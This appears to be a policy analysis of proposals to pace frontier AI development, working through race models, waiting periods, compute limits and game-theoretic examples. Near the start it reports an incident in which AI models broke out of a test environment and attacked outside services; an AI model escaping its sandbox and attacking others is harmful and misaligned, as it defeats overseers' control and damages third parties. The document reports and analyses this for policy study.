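In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace AI development. IFP identifies three claims behind the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that full automation would be dangerous, and that being able to pace development is a good response. IFP finds some support for the first claim and considers the other two harder to establish.

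In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He gives two reasons. One is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other is evidence that current systems are hard to control, from an incident in July when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

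Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of AI and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators can help verify that a company is keeping its promises, but their presence alone does not slow development.

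Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that no incident prompted the delay. The delay came soon after METR's report, but the timing is not evidence that Anthropic acted because it thought the self-improvement threshold was near.

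Another of Anthropic's measures explicitly addresses self-improvement. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this a first small step towards a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement ("full RSI"), in which AI models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and suggests that the law should initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

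OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different kind of limit, based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes, including that nobody knows how low perplexity can go and that the limit would not cover advances made after pretraining. They add that a developer could game the measure, for example with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z.

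None of Anthropic's measures halts AI development. Amodei says that pacing does not mean stopping training or technical progress, and he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic also kept releasing models, publishing its safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 around the time of the September essay.

### How much time the delays buy

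Amodei argued in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. Anthropic's own measures probably give developers much less time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

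Waiting before using a new model for research has a larger effect if a company does it every time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table compares its results with Lifland's.

| Waiting period | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
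|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | Not given separately | Not given separately | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | Not given |

The delays are short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their similarity doesn't confirm them. That forecasting model failed to predict the speed-up that METR reported. Its estimate of two to three days is also much smaller than the range of well over a year in the group's forecasts, so the date of a breakthrough wouldn't show whether the pretraining delay had mattered.

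Some critics think slowing down is the wrong response to an unknown threshold. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after seeing the 14-day wait. Häggström argues that the driver should stop.

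The comparison leaves out what the driver might do with the extra time. Amodei expects developers to use it to make AI safer, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model the safe level of capability rises over time. Slowing down helps if the safe level rises fast enough. Lifland thinks the safety work will take many years, longer than the US lead over China, so he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement.

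### Whether there is a finish line

IFP considers it possible that fully automating AI research would only keep capabilities growing at their current rate, without setting off runaway progress. Training data could run short, or gains in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check, might not carry over to messier work. Amodei objects to treating self-improvement as all-or-nothing. AI companies have used AI to improve their own systems for years, and a legal limit would have to fall somewhere between that and full recursive self-improvement.

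Even if a threshold exists, reaching it first may not be worth much. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that companies' racing does not show they have good reason to race, since they may be competing at what they are good at rather than at what is rewarded. Grace compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city in that position would have little reason to bring in a horse just because a rival was hurrying to do so.

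Grace's comparison works less well if a disaster would harm everyone. A city that leaves its own horse outside is safe from soldiers hidden in another city's horse, but an AI developer may not be safe from a rival's AI. In the earlier example based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it races because it expects somebody to build it. This supports Grace's warning that treating rivals as certain to race can lead people to give up on coordination too soon.

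## Whether not knowing the distance speeds or slows the AI race

A developer that doesn't know how far it is from runaway self-improvement might hurry in case the threshold is close, or take its time in case it isn't. The effect of not knowing depends on what the developer would otherwise have known. It probably slows a developer that would have learned the threshold was near, and speeds up one that would have learned it was far away. The effect is harder to predict relative to a developer that knows the threshold is at the average distance, because both expect the same wait.

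The threshold is the start of what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a "self-sustaining acceleration", which AI systems can keep going without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A forecast of when AI research will be fully automated isn't enough to determine how far away this threshold is.

### A prize that arrives on an unknown date

The next two examples are derivations, not published results. Suppose the prize is worth 100 when it arrives and the discount rate is 10% a year. A prize t years away is then worth 100e^(−0.1t) today.

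Known to be ten years away: 100e^(−1) = 37

Equally likely to be two or eighteen years away: ½ × 100e^(−0.2) + ½ × 100e^(−1.8) = ½ × 82 + ½ × 17 = 49

The average wait is ten years in both cases, but the uncertain prize is worth a third more. A developer that knew the prize was two years away would value it at 82, and one that knew it was eighteen years away would value it at 17. As with Grossman and Shapiro's single firm, arriving early adds more value than arriving equally late removes. Here, arriving eight years early adds 45 and arriving eight years late removes 20.

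Suppose it costs 6 a year to stay in the race. If the prize is certain to be ten years away, racing loses about 1, so the developer stays out. If the date is uncertain, racing is worth 30, so the developer enters. It quits after two years if the prize hasn't arrived, because sixteen more years of costs would exceed what the prize is worth at that point. Developers that would otherwise have stayed out can therefore enter because the date is uncertain, and some of them will quit if the prize doesn't arrive early.

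By the same arithmetic, uncertainty about timing raises the stakes of a bad outcome as well as a good one. A loss of 100 from a disaster counts as 49 instead of 37 if the disaster's date is uncertain in this way.

Real decision-makers may not value timing this way. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, note that standard discounting implies a preference for uncertain dates, but many people in experiments dislike them. The paper shows that this dislike can still be part of a consistent set of preferences. An executive who shares it might value the uncertain prize at less than 37.

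### A race of one step or two

A higher value doesn't necessarily mean more effort, because effort depends on what a firm would gain from its next success. In the two-step race solved earlier, tied rivals each work at 0.35 with two steps left and at 0.70 with one. Suppose they don't know whether one or two steps remain, and the first success ends the race with probability one half. If it doesn't, both firms learn that the race has a second step.

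The first firm to succeed either wins 1 or becomes a leader with one step left, which is worth 0.531. Its rival gets either nothing or the follower's position, worth 0.055. On average, the first success is worth

To the firm that succeeds: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.531 = 0.766

To its rival: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.055 = 0.028

If both firms work at h, the race is worth

V = (0.766h + 0.028h − h²/2) / (0.1 + 2h), with h = 0.766 − V

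Combining the two equations gives 1.5h² − 0.638h − 0.077 = 0, so h is 0.52 and V is 0.24. The average of 0.35 and 0.70 is also about 0.52. Not knowing the distance therefore slows the firms if the prize is near and speeds them up if it is far, but barely changes their average starting effort.

It does change how long the race takes.

| Steps the race turns out to need | Average wait if firms know | Average wait if they don't |
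|---|---|---|
| One | 0.72 years | 0.96 years |
| Two | 3.07 years | 2.60 years |
| Average | 1.89 years | 1.78 years |

Not knowing whether the race takes one step or two shortens it by about 6% on average. The firms lose some time when one step is enough, but they save more by hurrying through the first step when there are two.

Not knowing the distance also changes how the leader reacts to its own success. When the race is known to have two steps, the leader speeds up from 0.35 to 0.47 after completing the first. When the distance is unknown, it slows from 0.52 to 0.47, because it has just learned that the race isn't over. The follower's effort falls by half, to 0.25.

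These firms have a common target because both need the same number of steps to win. If each firm instead has its own even chance of needing a second step, level rivals start at 0.45. When one succeeds without winning, it speeds up to 0.58 and the follower works at 0.48. The follower keeps trying because its next success might still win, which keeps the leader working hard. Independent targets therefore slow the start but keep both firms competing after one moves ahead.

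### When the prize is unlikely to come soon

States may also hold back because they expect a long wait. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round, and until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress.

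Suppose being first to AGI is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 20, but each country's expected loss from disaster rises by 10, so the accelerating country's net gain is 10. Suppose also that accelerating alone yields 1 less than normal development in each year before AGI. If the countries can't change their choice later, as one version of the model assumes, restraint is stable when they expect AGI to take more than ten years.

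If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, four years pass on average before it does, and each country accelerates. If the chance is 5%, nineteen years pass on average, and both hold back. If the countries think the two cases equally likely, they expect to wait 11.5 years and hold back. Learning that AGI was near would then start a race. This model doesn't discount the future, so the countries behave as they would if they knew the average wait was 11.5 years.

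The result depends on the assumption that accelerating leaves a country worse off until the race ends. If faster development also earned a country more every year, a long wait would make restraint harder, unless each country could threaten to accelerate if another did.

### How fast labs would go if they knew

Gan models three labs that know how long the rest of the race will take. This stretch, which Gan calls the takeoff period, runs from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to devote to capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize for all of them, and a slower takeoff gives safety research more time to reduce the danger.

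| | Share of computing power on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, but speed doesn't affect who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule that binds every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even with such tiny shares, the takeoff finishes in a few years because computing power in the model doubles every six months and extra research has diminishing returns. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% adds only about four months.

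The figures for racing labs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes the 50% share. Gan then calculates that racing labs would choose that share if a one-year lead multiplied a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. So we can't use the model to predict how fast real labs will race, but it can show what would explain a race at the assumed speed.

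A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total disaster hazard over the takeoff by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much each month of lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. Under a single rule for all the labs, a reduction of just 0.25% would justify the delay. The first term, 0.75%, is three times that because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5%.

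The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. If Gan first stops speed from affecting who wins, the chance falls by 63 points, so the contest accounts for 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

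If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value of κ leads labs to choose the 50% share, because they would go faster even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5–10%. Those estimates aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a fast takeoff, but the split between the contest and the other causes is unreliable for a reader who thinks catastrophe is that unlikely.

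Publishing every capability finding immediately would also lower average research to the common rule's 0.06%, because each lab's work would then change the whole industry's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

Gan is less hopeful about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. If it led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs had the same safety share and followed a common rule on speed,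 the chance would be 4%. If only one lab adopted that rule's pace, the chance would still be 57%.

The next table holds the effect of a head start fixed and varies how long the takeoff would last if half of computing power went to research.

| Takeoff at a 50% research share | Research share when labs race | Takeoff when labs race | Takeoff under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 63 months |
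| 12 months | 95% | 9 months | 65 months |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 69 months |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 74 months |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 84 months |

Labs race harder when the takeoff is shorter. Gan assumes that the total danger at a 50% share is the same for every takeoff length, so each month of a short takeoff is more dangerous. Going faster then lets a lab avoid more time at a dangerous level of capability, which offsets more of the benefit of waiting for safety research.

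In all these cases, the labs know how long the takeoff will last. The results suggest that finding out could be risky. If a takeoff were equally likely to last 12 or 24 months, labs that learned which would devote an average of 66% to research, compared with 50% if they knew it would last 18 months. Gan doesn't solve the case in which labs must choose without knowing the length.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

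Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Tan describes the standard argument that firms should delay an irreversible investment until they know more. Tan also cites Weeds (2002), who found that two rivals may both hold back if the uncertainty is great enough. But the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting.

A firm can also wait for its rival to take the risk. When firms choose between deploying now and testing first, as in Choi and colleagues' model, a rival's deployment can show whether a similar system is safe.

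Suppose there is a 60% chance that both systems are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. A firm alone in the market earns 100 per period from a safe system and loses 100 on an unsafe one before withdrawing it. Firms that deploy together split the gain or loss. A firm that deploys a safe system before the other keeps a larger share of the market afterwards. The paper's formulas give these values over two equally weighted periods.

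| What the firms do | Test catches 70% of unsafe systems, early firm keeps 60% of the market | Test catches all unsafe systems, early firm keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy now | 10 | 10 |
| The firm deploys now, its rival waits | 4 | 16 |
| The firm waits, its rival deploys now | 16 | 4 |
| Both wait | 4.7 | 20 |

In the middle column, each firm wants the other to deploy first so that it can learn from the result. Each therefore prefers to wait whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both deployed now. In the last column, testing makes the rival's experience unnecessary, and a firm loses by deploying second. Each firm then prefers to match its rival's choice, so the fear of deploying second can start a race that both would rather avoid.

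Competition has different effects as the risk rises. With an early firm that keeps 60% of the market, and gains and losses of 100, it can cause premature deployment when the chance of an unsafe system is between 50% and about 55%, and too much waiting when it is between 55% and 73%. Above that, neither firm deploys early, with or without competition. (These ranges assume that firms with two possible equilibria end up in the better one.)

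The case for waiting is much weaker for runaway self-improvement, since a rival's failure might leave nobody in a position to learn from it.

### When states would rather pause

States that fear such a failure may choose to pause. The next table gives numerical values for the harm thresholds in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for two states that get nothing from losing the race. Harm is measured in multiples of the value of winning safely. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability and carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

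| States' positions | Paper's uncertainty measure | Both race if harm is below | In between | Both pause if harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.1 | 1.6 | Both race or both pause | 8.9 |
| Level | 0.2 | 0.8 | Both race or both pause | 2.2 |
| Leader 0.2 ahead | 0.1 | 1.4 | Leader pauses, follower races | 3.6 |
| Leader 0.2 ahead | 0.2 | 0.7 | Leader pauses, follower races | 1.6 |

More uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain because cutting safety becomes a less reliable way to win. When the states are level in the race, whether they pause can depend on trust.

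The paper describes its measure as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and which state is better able to build it. But in the formulas one of the states always wins, and the measure affects only how much the winner depends on luck. The measure is the inverse of decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, and doubt about the distance alone doesn't change it. The result therefore supports a pause when nobody knows who will win, but uncertainty about how long the race will take isn't enough on its own.

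### Not knowing how dangerous the path is

The danger that leads states to pause may itself be unknown. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1 and causes expected damage r to both players.

If the damage from two starts adds up, each player starts whenever r is below 1, even though both would be better off not starting when r is above one half. If there is a single shared danger, so that two starts do no more damage than one, the players may start even when r is above 1. For example, when r is 1.5, a player whose rival starts gets −0.5 by also starting and −1.5 by holding back. If the rival holds back, holding back is better. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours deciding whether to light candles in a house that may be extremely flammable.

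Not knowing r can make players more or less likely to start, as a small extension of the case where damage adds up shows. If r is equally likely to be 0.25 or 1.25, the average is 0.75 and both players start, but they would start only half the time if they learned r first. If r is equally likely to be 0.25 or 2.25, the average is 1.25 and neither starts, but they would start half the time if they learned r first. Research into the danger would therefore slow players who were about to go ahead, and might lead players who were holding back to start.

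### Conditions that push each way

Most of the conditions that matter can push in both directions.

| Condition | How it can speed up the race | How it can slow the race |
|---|---|---|
| Common target | Level rivals start fast because the next success may win everything | A follower no faster than the leader has little hope and may quit, so the leader can ease off |
| Independent targets | A follower may need less work than the leader, so both keep trying | Level rivals start more slowly because falling behind costs them less |
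| Level rivals | A small burst of effort or a cut in safety may decide who wins | Each may wait for the other to test a risky system |
| Rivals far apart | A follower may race to overtake a leader that pauses | The leader can afford to be careful |
| Visible progress | Rivals that see they are close may cut corners | Each can check that the other has slowed down |
| Hidden progress | Each may fear that the other is about to win, and neither can verify a pause | Rivals can't tell when they are close enough for cutting corners to pay |
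| Disaster on the same path | Each may go ahead because it expects the other to do so anyway | A pause may prevent the disaster or give safety research time to catch up |
| No disaster on the path | An uncertain date can make the prize worth more than a known date with the same average | Firms may quit when an early prize fails to appear |
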